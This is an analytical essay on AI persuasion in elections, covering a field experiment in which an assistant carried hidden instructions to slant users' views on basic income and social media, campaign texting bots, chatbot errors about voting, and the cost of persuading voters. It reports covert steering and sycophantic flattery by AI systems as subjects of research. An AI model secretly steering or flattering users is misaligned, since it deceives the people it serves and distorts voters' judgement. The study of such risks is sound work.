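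The open conversation has one advantage in this comparison because people answered the questions minutes after it ended, while many of the covert messages had reached people weeks earlier. In the British experiments with GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at that rate, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, four times the covert effect. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have tested this, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

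### Why the covert messages did so little

Over the eight weeks, the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter it.

After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers stepped in to raise exposure. On 9 September they added an economics story to the daily news digest on the assistant's home screen, and a week later they added suggested questions about money and the economy. All three groups got both features, which kept the comparison fair. Exposure then nearly doubled in three weeks, to 60%. At the earlier pace, reaching that level would have taken another 11 weeks.

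The messages also had little effect on the people who received them. The hidden instruction had raised the share of people who got an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the researchers divided the average effect, 0.034, by 0.51. The result, about 0.07, is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The tenfold gap is therefore partly because many people got no such argument, which roughly halved the effect, but mostly because each message was weak.

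The covert persuasion was probably weak because it was brief and came in the middle of answers about something else. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as the bottom third, but the researchers found no sign that their views changed more.

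The AI models were able to persuade people in a separate survey experiment before the launch. A single conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations when DeepSeek argued and by 0.82 when Claude did.

Arguments against basic income were harder to make covertly than arguments for it. The assistant often described the policy and its supposed benefits before expressing doubts, and supporters' views shifted less than opponents' did (0.022 compared with 0.057). In the open conversation, however, supporters' views shifted nearly twice as far as opponents'. A covert campaigner might have similar trouble attacking a candidate, since it has to introduce the candidate before it can criticise them.

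### When the user raises the subject

A smaller test in the same project had a rather different result. In late July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with one of two versions of the assistant, assigned at random. One version had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, to leave out the harms unless the user mentioned them, and to steer web searches towards favourable sources. The other version gave a balanced account.

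The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation on basic income. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was too small to detect. Velez and colleagues had not registered this test in advance, and the subjects differ, so the comparison with basic income is loose. But it suggests that hidden persuasion is weak when an assistant has to wait for an opening and then keep to one sentence, not simply because it is hidden.

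This is the more worrying of the two results for elections. A voter who asks an assistant to compare the candidates for governor has already raised the subject and expects a long answer full of facts. The assistant could slant that answer without changing the subject or sounding pushy.

### What users noticed

People who used the covert assistant were slightly more likely to say that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. All four differences were between 0.12 and 0.14 points on five-point scales and only just significant. The open persuader was much more obvious. People rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely than a chat about autumn to be trying to persuade them, compared with 0.13 for the covert assistant.

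Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because steering users hard enough to matter would annoy them and attract attention. As further support, they took the opening messages of 437 covert conversations, generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction, and had a model trained on people's preferences score the original and new replies. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs.

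The commercial penalty is less certain than the trade-off. People with the covert assistant trusted it as much as the control group trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages. But the researchers were paying them to hold ten conversations a week, so their usage may not predict what annoyed customers would do. Unlike the participants, most customers also have a reason to stay because their assistant holds years of their files and habits.

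Another weakness of covert steering is that it has to appear in the text. Outside auditors could ask an assistant the same questions every week and check whether its answers had become more political. This would work well against a provider that slanted every answer about a candidate, but less well against one whose assistant behaved like the experimental one, which chose its side according to each user's views and steered one conversation in thirty.

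### How far the result applies

Several features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion look stronger than it would be in practice. It is easier to change people's minds about basic income than about abortion or a presidential race. The researchers also pushed participants towards conversations about economics and paid them to use the assistant regularly.

Other features of the study suggest that assistants could be more persuasive than it found. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, and deliberately kept them restrained. A company could also train a model to persuade, and in the British experiments, differences in training produced some of the largest gains in persuasiveness. Participants had used the assistant for only a month when the steering began, and had agreed in advance that they might see persuasive material. Velez and colleagues think that slanting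 the sources an assistant finds on the web could have larger effects, but the main experiment didn't test this. Politicians are already trying to influence what chatbots find and repeat about them.

The participants were unusual too. Fewer than one in a thousand invited people enrolled. Of the final group, 51% were registered Democrats and 17% Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in the three states. They were also more likely than average to have voted in 2024. It is hard to say which way this biases the result, because politically engaged people are usually harder to persuade, but people who sign up to test an assistant may like AI more than most.

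The experiment covered only one policy. A company might instead tilt the assistant's answers slightly to the left or right on everything, but nobody has tested this. Such a tilt would reach many more users and give auditors many more chances to catch it.

### How often people ask about elections

Assistants can sway voters with slanted answers only if people ask them about elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

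The last figure comes to only about 25 conversations. The company's research tool sorted the conversations by having Claude read each one and answer a fixed set of questions about it. A few sorting mistakes would change such a small number considerably, but it is still safe to say that few conversations include a request for a voting recommendation.

A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people, because regular users have so many of them. In the field experiment, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms, which came to 1,501 conversations among 3,160 participants, or nearly one for every two people. Some participants will have had several of these conversations, and most of the others will have had none.

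Interest also rises near a vote. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data from April and May 2026, when eight of the states with enough data held primaries and 22 had yet to hold theirs. The primaries raised politics' share of conversations by about a fifth. Nationally, politics made up about half a percent of conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation.

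The rise in November was far larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. That is ten times the share in late September. The field experiment ended its last survey on 1 October, so it missed the weeks when people consulted assistants most about politics.

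Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Few voters know much about these contests, and ordinary campaigns have some of their largest effects on ballot measures. A biased assistant would therefore have the best chance to persuade voters where they have the least other information to weigh against what it tells them.

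All these figures come from Claude, whose users may differ from those of other assistants. Surveys cover chatbot use more broadly but in less detail. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that about half of American adults use chatbots and that about 42% of those users use them to search for information. Neither figure is specific to elections.

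NPR also describes a heavy user, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican except when the candidate belongs to Donald Trump's movement, and asked about immigration, where he leans left. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. It also declined to assume that a little-known Democratic candidate for the Senate held her party's usual positions on immigration. Few paid participants in survey experiments would have spent this much time with an AI or told it this much about themselves.

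### Whether the answers are reliable

An assistant can affect a vote without anyone intending it to. It could keep someone from voting by giving them the wrong registration deadline, or change who they vote for by misstating a candidate's record.

In October 2026 a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting, and 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the ordinary website.

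*An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test Anthropic had run in the spring with more than 600 questions about the midterms. Claude searched the web for more than nine in ten of them. Searching should prevent many outdated answers, but a chatbot can still misread what it finds or find an outdated page. The two tests measured different things, so Claude could do well on Anthropic's and badly on the nonprofit's.

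Mistakes of this kind are serious for the voters who rely on them. They would change who wins only if they affected one side's voters more than the other's, for instance because one party's supporters used a less accurate chatbot or more often needed to register late. I know of no evidence on either point.

Opinions about candidates are harder to mark as right or wrong. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that pushes people further in the direction they already lean, leaving them more confident without having learned much. Johnson had noticed this too and called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". This flattery harms voters' judgement, but it pushes each side towards its own candidate, so much of the effect on the result should cancel out. A bias shared by the models would not cancel out, and it would be hard for outsiders to trace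 because companies don't disclose how they train their assistants or choose sources. OpenAI says it monitors its models to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral.

### Simon's case against mass persuasion

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, accepts the laboratory results but doubts they will matter much in elections. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

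In his earlier article, Simon cites Cambridge Analytica as a precedent. After 2016 many people believed that the consultancy had swung the American presidential election and the Brexit referendum with personally targeted messages, but later research largely debunked the idea. Simon also expects people to discount what chatbots tell them, as they already discount politicians and news outlets they distrust.

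Skeptics' best evidence that assistants won't sway many voters is the field experiment by Velez and colleagues. They had paid users, a convenient subject and two persuasive models, yet they failed to reach four people in ten and barely moved the rest. The claim that people will discount what chatbots say has less support. Someone who discusses his ballot with ChatGPT for hours is not treating it as warily as he would a politician, and participants who sensed some bias in the assistant went on trusting it about as much as before.

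One reply to Simon is that attention may become less scarce. Anthropic reports that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier American election, and that by Election Day one conversation in twenty was about voting. The people in those conversations had come to Claude for help with the election, so it already had their attention. Simon's second obstacle, if it is the strength of existing views, is also smaller in a race for county judge, where most voters have no view to change.

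The other reply is that very few votes can decide a close election, and Velez and colleagues say that an effect as small as theirs could matter in one. That is true, but several conditions would have to hold at once. The provider's assistant would need to be popular among people who vote in that election, the slant would have to go unnoticed until polling day, and rival assistants and ordinary campaigning would have to not cancel its effect. The one-point effect would also have to be real, and the experiment cannot rule out that it was zero.

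Tadepalli adds that every campaign and intelligence agency can get persuasive AI, so somebody should have seen it working by now. This is a good argument against large effects, but it is little evidence against a shift of a point or less among the users of one assistant, which nobody could detect from an election result. Velez and colleagues needed a control group and thousands of participants to get even a borderline estimate.

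Simon worries more about trust. If people come to believe that politicians use AI to meddle with elections, they may stop accepting the results, even if the meddling is slight or imaginary. A party that narrowly lost could accuse a popular assistant of covertly steering voters, and neither the vote count nor the assistant's current answers would disprove it. Only a record of what the assistant told voters, collected before the election, could do that.

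## Campaigns that let AI talk to voters

In December 2023, voters in Pennsylvania began getting phone calls from "Ashley", an AI canvassing for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress. Ashley called thousands of people in one weekend, according to the Inquirer's *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI political campaign caller*. It used each voter's profile to choose which issues to raise. It could also speak more than 20 languages, which iNFOnews.ca says appealed to the campaign because many refugees live in the district. Ashley told people it was an AI, and its makers deliberately gave it a robotic voice.

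Ilya Mouzykantskii, who ran Civox, the company behind Ashley, expected to be making tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of that year. In January 2024, AI-generated calls in Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The next month the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, made Mouzykantskii's plan harder by ruling that calls with AI-generated voices generally need the recipient's consent. Daniels lost her primary that April. By the 2026 midterms, the AI campaigners in the news were sending texts instead of making calls.

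### Text conversations in the 2026 midterms

A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explains in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. Convos, a company that sells these systems, tells campaigns to keep the first text short and end it with a question. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, calls the product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" and says it replies within 30 seconds in any language. Convos worked for 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work for more than 100 in 2026. By July, it had reached about half that number.

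In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging a Republican congressman in West Virginia, describes himself as "personally pretty against AI". His campaign still used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel "seen and listened to".

The bots record what voters care about, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. A voter who writes that her local hospital is closing reaches the campaign only if someone on the staff reads her message, but she may feel equally well heard if nobody does, because the software is good at seeming attentive. Campaigns could also misjudge what voters care about, because the few people who answer political texts are not a representative sample.

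Some bots write as if they were the candidate. Subtext, a texting company that helps to sell one of them, says the bot passes sensitive or complex conversations to a staff member and otherwise needs no supervision. Nathan Rifkin, whose company runs texting for progressive campaigns, told NPR that people can lead chatbots to say "pretty horrific things", which is worse if the words appear to be the candidate's. Rifkin sells a competing service, but the risk is real. Voters may also wrongly believe they are texting the candidate, which is a more basic mistake than one about policy.

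Nobody knows how many campaigns use these bots. Consultants told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster, and Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones said they used AI daily. Those figures cover every use of AI, most of which voters never see. Some Republican campaigns, for example, use software to poll simulated voters. Several Democratic campaigns are known to have let AI talk to voters, but vendors say most clients want to keep their use of it quiet, so the public examples may not be typical.

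### How many people answer

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. That would be 5 to 20 long conversations for every thousand people texted.

He also said that Vector had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. If each text had gone to a different person, a 5% response rate would have produced 125,000 replies. The response rate and the conversation count could both be right if many people received several texts, or if most replies were too short to count as conversations, such as "stop".

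| Outreach | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convos in Wisconsin, 2026 | People who replied, out of those texted | 0.9% |
| Vector Political, 2026 | People who respond, by the company's estimate | 5% to 10% |
| Vector Political, 2026 | Conversations per text sent | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Subtext's candidate bot | Highest response rate | 4.77% |
| Chen and colleagues' Meta advertisements | People who wrote at least two messages, out of those who saw the offer | 0.9% |

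Subtext calls its rate nearly five times the industry standard, which would put the standard at about 1%. But this compares a vendor's best result with an average, which will always favour the vendor. The Wisconsin figure is the most useful vendor figure because it covers a whole programme. It is also close to what Chen and colleagues found when they offered people a dollar to talk.

Reply rates may fall. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters have stopped reading political texts and that Apple's newer software can filter these texts out of the main inbox. Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns with technology, told NPR that texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI is a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate". A bot that makes texting cheaper could add to the overuse.

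### The Wisconsin Supreme Court election

Convos is best known for its work on the 7 April 2026 election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Its client was Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political action committee (a group that raises and spends money to influence elections). The committee supported the liberal judge Chris Taylor, who defeated the conservative Maria Lazar.

Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the committee texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied. The conversations took place over less than three weeks (Deseret News, 2026). One text invited questions about Taylor's record and continued, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". Most people would probably understand from this that they were dealing with software,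 but it is less clear that they would expect it was meant to help Taylor.

The organisers said they wanted voters to "make an informed decision". Carroll said that, unlike ChatGPT, the bot relied only on material from Defend Our Courts. This should reduce the risk of invented claims, but it also means that a voter who asked about Lazar could hear only what her opponents had supplied. Taylor's campaign said it couldn't control outside groups, so a voter who felt misled would have had trouble holding the candidate responsible.

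These figures come from the seller and its client, and they count texts and replies, not votes. Wisconsin Public Radio mentions no control group or random assignment. Taylor's victory doesn't show that the bot affected the result, because she won by 20 points, according to PBS Wisconsin. *Voter turnout in Wisconsin Supreme Court elections in the past decade* (Pirlot, 2026) puts the number of votes at about 1.5 million, so her lead was roughly 300,000. Even if the bot had converted 10,000 Lazar voters, Taylor would have won by about 280,000 without it.

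The opening texts might also have affected people who never replied, as campaign texts can. Katherine Haenschen and colleagues tested ordinary campaign texts against a control group during the 2018 midterms. Northeastern University reports that the texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. If the Wisconsin texts had the same effect, they got about 2,750 more people to vote, but a plain reminder without AI might have done the same.

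Haenschen's team used official records to check whether the people it had texted voted, rather than relying on their memories, according to Northeastern University (2026). Defend Our Courts could have done the same cheaply. If it had texted only a random half of its 1.1 million people, comparing the two halves' voting records would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a turnout effect of 0.25 points. It could also have sent half of the people an ordinary text and the other half an invitation to chat, to measure what the AI added. To find out whom people voted for, it would have needed a survey, or precincts randomly assigned to get the texts.

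Evidence of this kind was still missing after the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a meeting of researchers and policy experts held days before the vote. Published two weeks after the vote, it still lists the technology's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions.

### A committee that uses AI as its staff

On 22 September 2026 the New Hampshire activist Aaron Day launched StarkFreedom, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that StarkFreedom planned to spend up to $2.5 million on third-party candidates in four close Senate races. Day wanted to punish the Republican Party by drawing votes from its candidates so that Democrats would win.

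AI was to handle research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and the committee's digital operations. That is most of the work of a small campaign, but Day made the main decision by choosing the aim. He also explained it to journalists and asked his supporters to vote for Edmond Laplante, the Constitution Party's candidate in New Hampshire. Federal law also requires a committee's treasurer, or an agent the treasurer appoints, to authorise its spending. An AI might still have had considerable influence if it recommended where the money should go and people approved whatever it recommended. Griffiths's account of the AI's tasks leaves unclear how much people would check its work.

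The plan needed a third-party candidate to win more votes than the margin between the two main candidates. That happened in 2016, when Day won nearly 18,000 votes for the same state's other Senate seat and the Democrat beat the Republican by 1,017. But nobody knows whom his voters would have chosen without him, or whether they would have voted at all. In a September 2026 poll, Laplante had 2% and the Democrat led by 11 points.

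Like Fung and Lessig's Clogger, StarkFreedom promotes candidates to affect somebody else's chances, but unlike Clogger, it is open about this, at least to people who read the news. A voter who saw only an advertisement praising Laplante wouldn't learn that the people paying for it wanted a Democrat to win. This is a strong reason to call the advertisement manipulative, and it would be just as strong if a human had written every word.

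### What voters think of being canvassed by AI

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied how people react to being invited to talk with a campaign, whereas most persuasion experiments begin after someone has agreed to take part. They gave 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons a description of a campaign's planned outreach on issues those people considered very important. They randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade people, and whether people would deal with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

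In both countries, people found contact with the chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial, and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also thought less of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. Saying that the aim was to persuade had similar negative effects, whoever was doing the persuading.

The researchers report a consistent penalty for AI on five measures but, a little surprisingly, not on the sixth, willingness to take part. Perhaps most people don't want to discuss politics with any campaign, and that reluctance limits the number of conversations more than the use of AI does.

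Jungherr and Rauchfleisch offer different reasons for the two dislikes. People resist when they sense that someone wants to limit their choices, and they resist more strongly on issues that matter to them. With AI, they may object to the speaker. A volunteer at the door might believe what she says, and voters can hold her to account for it, at least in principle, but they have no assurance of either with a machine.

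Participants only read about the contact, so their answers measure attitudes to the idea. Someone who dislikes the idea might still find a chatbot useful when it answers a question about a school budget. Others might find real contact more annoying than a description of it, such as a woman in Cleveland who told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and has no idea who is sending them.

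This dislike also probably doesn't lose candidates votes. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, surveyed more than 7,600 Americans in 2024 and found that people generally disliked AI in campaigns, deceptive uses most of all. But in an experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, parties that used AI deceptively lost no significant support, even among their opponents. Participants instead became more supportive of strict regulation, including a complete ban on developing AI.

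The two studies seem to disagree about whether the sender suffers. The most likely reason is that Americans already have firm opinions of the two main parties, so one more offence changes little, but it can do more damage to an organisation they have only just heard about. If so, a little-known candidate or committee risks more by using a chatbot than a national party does, though these campaigns are also the least able to afford human staff.

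### Whether "this is an AI" weakens the message

Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label doesn't make a written message less persuasive, but this applies to people who read the message. A label on a campaign's opening text might stop some people from replying, so the campaign would persuade fewer people even if its arguments were just as strong.

Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, says the opposite can happen. He told Campaigns & Elections that his company encourages clients to disclose the use of AI in the first text, and that some people reply more readily and talk longer when they know. He called this evidence anecdotal. His claim is plausible, since people may feel freer to ask a machine a basic question or to stop answering it. But he could hear only from people who wrote back, and most of those put off by the label would have stayed silent.

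A vendor could test in a day whether labeling its texts as AI changes how many voters reply. If Convos had put a clear AI label on a random half of its 1.1 million Wisconsin texts and none on the rest, it could have detected a change in the reply rate as small as 0.05 percentage points. It would also have needed to compare how the two groups voted, because any extra replies might have come mostly from people who already supported the candidate.

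### Election law

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A bot that befriended lonely voters under a false identity might meet the first two conditions. The third would be harder to meet, because it isn't obvious what significant harm a voter suffers by voting for one lawful candidate instead of another.

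The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence the result of an election or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software that plans canvassing routes. A chatbot that argues for a candidate would be covered, and its makers would have to manage its risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this kind of system.

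Two simpler European rules may matter more in practice. From August 2026 the Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. A separate regulation, which took effect in October 2025, requires political advertisements to show who paid for them and restricts the use of personal data to target them.

American rules vary by state. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 21 states have no limits on AI in campaign materials. Most of the others only require labels on ads that show a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, and many of those laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before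 an election.

Congress has also concentrated on faked recordings. One bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would ban knowingly using AI-made recordings of federal candidates to trick voters or raise money. It was still in committee in May 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Even if it passed, it wouldn't apply to a text bot that impersonated nobody and misled voters with a selection of true facts.

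### AI companies' own rules

The companies that make the models can be stricter than the law. OpenAI has forbidden political campaigning with its models in its usage policies of October 2025. It enforced an earlier version in January 2024 by cutting off a developer that had built a chatbot for a super PAC to imitate Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate. Anthropic used to ban all campaign material, but since September 2025 its policy has allowed ordinary political writing while forbidding deception and the targeting of voters.

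A company can't enforce such rules without knowing what its customers are doing. Ashley's makers combined more than 20 AI models, some open, and wouldn't tell iNFOnews.ca whether any came from OpenAI or other companies that restrict campaign use. A campaign can also avoid this oversight by running an open model on its own computers. It might not lose much, since the small free model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in Britain became as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

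## How many votes AI persuasion could move

A campaign with a persuasive chatbot still needs enough voters to talk to it, and enough of them to hold on to their new opinion until they vote. A short formula combines these requirements:

votes switched = votes cast × reach × effect × persistence

Reach is the share of voters who have the conversation. Effect is the share of those voters who switch from one candidate to the other because of it, and persistence is the fraction of that effect that remains on polling day. Each voter who switches between the two candidates changes the margin by two votes.

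### A race with a million votes

Suppose a million people vote and candidate A trails B by 1.5 percentage points, or 15,000 votes. A needs 7,501 of B's voters to switch. A's campaign has an AI that talks to 5% of voters and persuades 4% of those to switch to A, and a third of those switches last until polling day. All of these numbers are assumptions. They give 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 1/3, or about 667 switches, less than a tenth of what A needs. At the same rates, the AI would have to talk to about 56% of voters for A to win.

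Even if reach, effect and persistence were all twice as high, the AI would switch only 5,333 votes and A would still lose. If all three were half as high, it would switch 83.

In percentage points, the AI can overturn a margin of up to 2 × reach × effect × persistence, regardless of the size of the electorate. In this example, that is 0.13 points. A Democrat won New Hampshire's Senate seat in 2016 by 1,017 votes, or about 0.14 points, so the AI would have fallen just short even there.

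The table changes one or more assumptions at a time.

| Scenario | Reach | Effect (points) | Persistence | Switches per million votes | Largest margin overturned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 4 | One third | 667 | 0.13 |
| Reach of the Wisconsin texts | 0.7% | 4 | One third | 93 | 0.02 |
| Effect in the American election experiment | 5% | 1.3 | One third | 217 | 0.04 |
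| Every conversation just before the vote | 5% | 4 | All | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Covert steering by a popular assistant | 30% | 1 | Already included | 3,000 | 0.6 |

A reach of 5% is generous. About 10,000 people replied to the bot in Wisconsin, in an election with about 1.5 million votes.

The 4-point effect appears to be the 3.9 points by which the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters in the American experiment, a figure that AEI and others reported. The experiment measured a change in those voters' preferences, not in how they voted.

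People's stated votes are a better guide. Harris's lead over Trump was 5.3 percentage points larger among people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI than among those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. If each AI caused half of that gap, one AI changed the margin by about 2.7 points, equivalent to 1.3 people per hundred switching their vote. The same calculation gives about 4.6 switches per hundred for Canada and 4.0 for Poland. So four per hundred is a reasonable guess for an election like Poland's, but about three times too high for an American presidential race. If the AI switched 1.3 voters per hundred and a third of that effect lasted, A would lose even if the AI talked to every voter.

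Effects were much larger in experiments on policy, where leading models raised the share of Americans who agreed with them about the minimum wage or college tuition by 12 to 19 points. An effect of 15 points would raise the example's 667 switches to 2,500, but that figure doesn't apply to a contest between candidates, because people can change their minds about a policy without changing their vote. The AI in those experiments also argued against whatever each person already believed, whereas a campaign's AI would spend some of its time on people who already planned to vote for its candidate. The larger figure better suits a ballot measure, where people vote on the policy itself.

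Holding every conversation just before the vote would triple the number of switches. But A's campaign would then have only a few days to talk to 50,000 people, and voters in a general election are hardest to persuade at that point.

The formula also assumes that the people who talk to the AI are as easy to persuade as typical voters, and it leaves out turnout. If the AI only increased turnout among A's supporters, A would need 15,001 more of them to vote, because each would change the margin by one.

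### What it costs to persuade a voter

In 2025 Chen and colleagues compared the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with advertisements. They began with two survey experiments on 10,417 people recruited through Prolific.

In the first experiment, some people watched the teacher's three-minute video about college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The researchers based Claude's instructions on training materials for human canvassers, so it listened, acknowledged people's feelings and tried to build rapport. Claude moved people by 0.36 of a point on the five-point scale, almost exactly as much as the video. Five weeks later the two effects were still nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.20. Claude told some people that it was an AI and others that it was human, which made no detectable difference.

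A long video may be an unfairly strong comparison, so the second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and covered college tuition, transgender people's use of public restrooms and the minimum wage. On the minimum wage, both the chatbot and the advertisement argued the conservative side. Across the three issues, the advertisements and the chatbot changed the share of people who agreed by almost exactly the same amount. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements moved opinion by 0.06 of a point more than the chatbot did.

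The researchers then used their Meta ads to estimate the cost of a conversation, with and without the one-dollar payment, and compared it with the cost of unskippable YouTube ads.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
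| Chatbot, for a dollar, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the third column. In the first experiment, the video and the chatbot each raised agreement by about five points after five weeks. Chen and colleagues counted the chatbot's full effect but, for YouTube, only 1% of the video's, which was the lowest of their specialists' guesses.

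If the researchers had used the specialists' median guess of 14% for YouTube, an advertisement there would cost about $7 per voter persuaded, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost between $340 and $530 per voter. The chatbot may deserve a smaller discount, because a person who answers an advertisement and starts typing has chosen to pay attention, while a YouTube viewer may just be waiting for the video to start. But it is hard to justify assuming that the chatbot keeps a hundred times as much of its effect in real life as the advertisement does. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people from Prolific seemed more willing to engage with it than people from Meta.

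A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is someone who came to agree with a policy on college tuition. Changing that person's vote would presumably cost more.

The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published the paper in 2026. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published range as $48 to $75, with the upper end a dollar higher than before. The first experiment now has 5,150 participants instead of 5,198, which fits the total of 10,417 better. The conclusions are the same.

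### Why a cheaper method may not grow

Chen and colleagues also estimated how many people each method could persuade across the United States. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. A month on YouTube could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes. Showing the one-dollar offer to 130 million adults on Meta would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

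The paper concludes that advertising is easier to scale, although on these figures the Meta campaign would gain more votes than the YouTube one. To gain 57,000 votes, the Meta campaign would have to make its offer to 130 million people, half the country's adults, which works out to only about 440 votes per million. To grow further, it would need to win over some of the 99% who had ignored the offer of a dollar, whereas an advertiser can buy another month of ads. The researchers think that even 57,000 may be too high, because their offer came from a university and people tend to respond to universities more than to other organisations.

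Candidate A would also struggle to get enough voters to talk to the chatbot. Talking to 56% of a million voters at $2.64 each would cost about $1.5 million, which many statewide campaigns could afford. But only 102 of the 8,253 people who saw the one-dollar offer wrote anything to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the offer to all million voters would get A only about 12,000 conversations, at a total cost of about $33,000.

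A more persuasive model helps only with voters who talk to it. In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models and 12,988 people, and this time the chatbots persuaded people more than the advertisements did. The chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage they moved opinion by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement.

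The second comparison is weaker because the minimum-wage advertisement failed to load and people saw a blank page. The researchers instead used the advertisement's 9.7-point effect from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots would still have been more persuasive without the adjustment.

If the new models' effects last as well as the old models' did, an effect one and a half times as large would cut the cost per persuaded voter by a third. This experiment measured opinions only right after the conversation, so it did not test whether the effects last.

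### When both campaigns have an AI

If B's campaign uses the same AI and reaches as many voters, it offsets A's 667 votes and the result is the same as without AI. But most of the voters reached would still hear from only one side's AI. If each campaign reaches a random 5% of voters, about 95,000 people talk to one AI and 2,500 talk to both.

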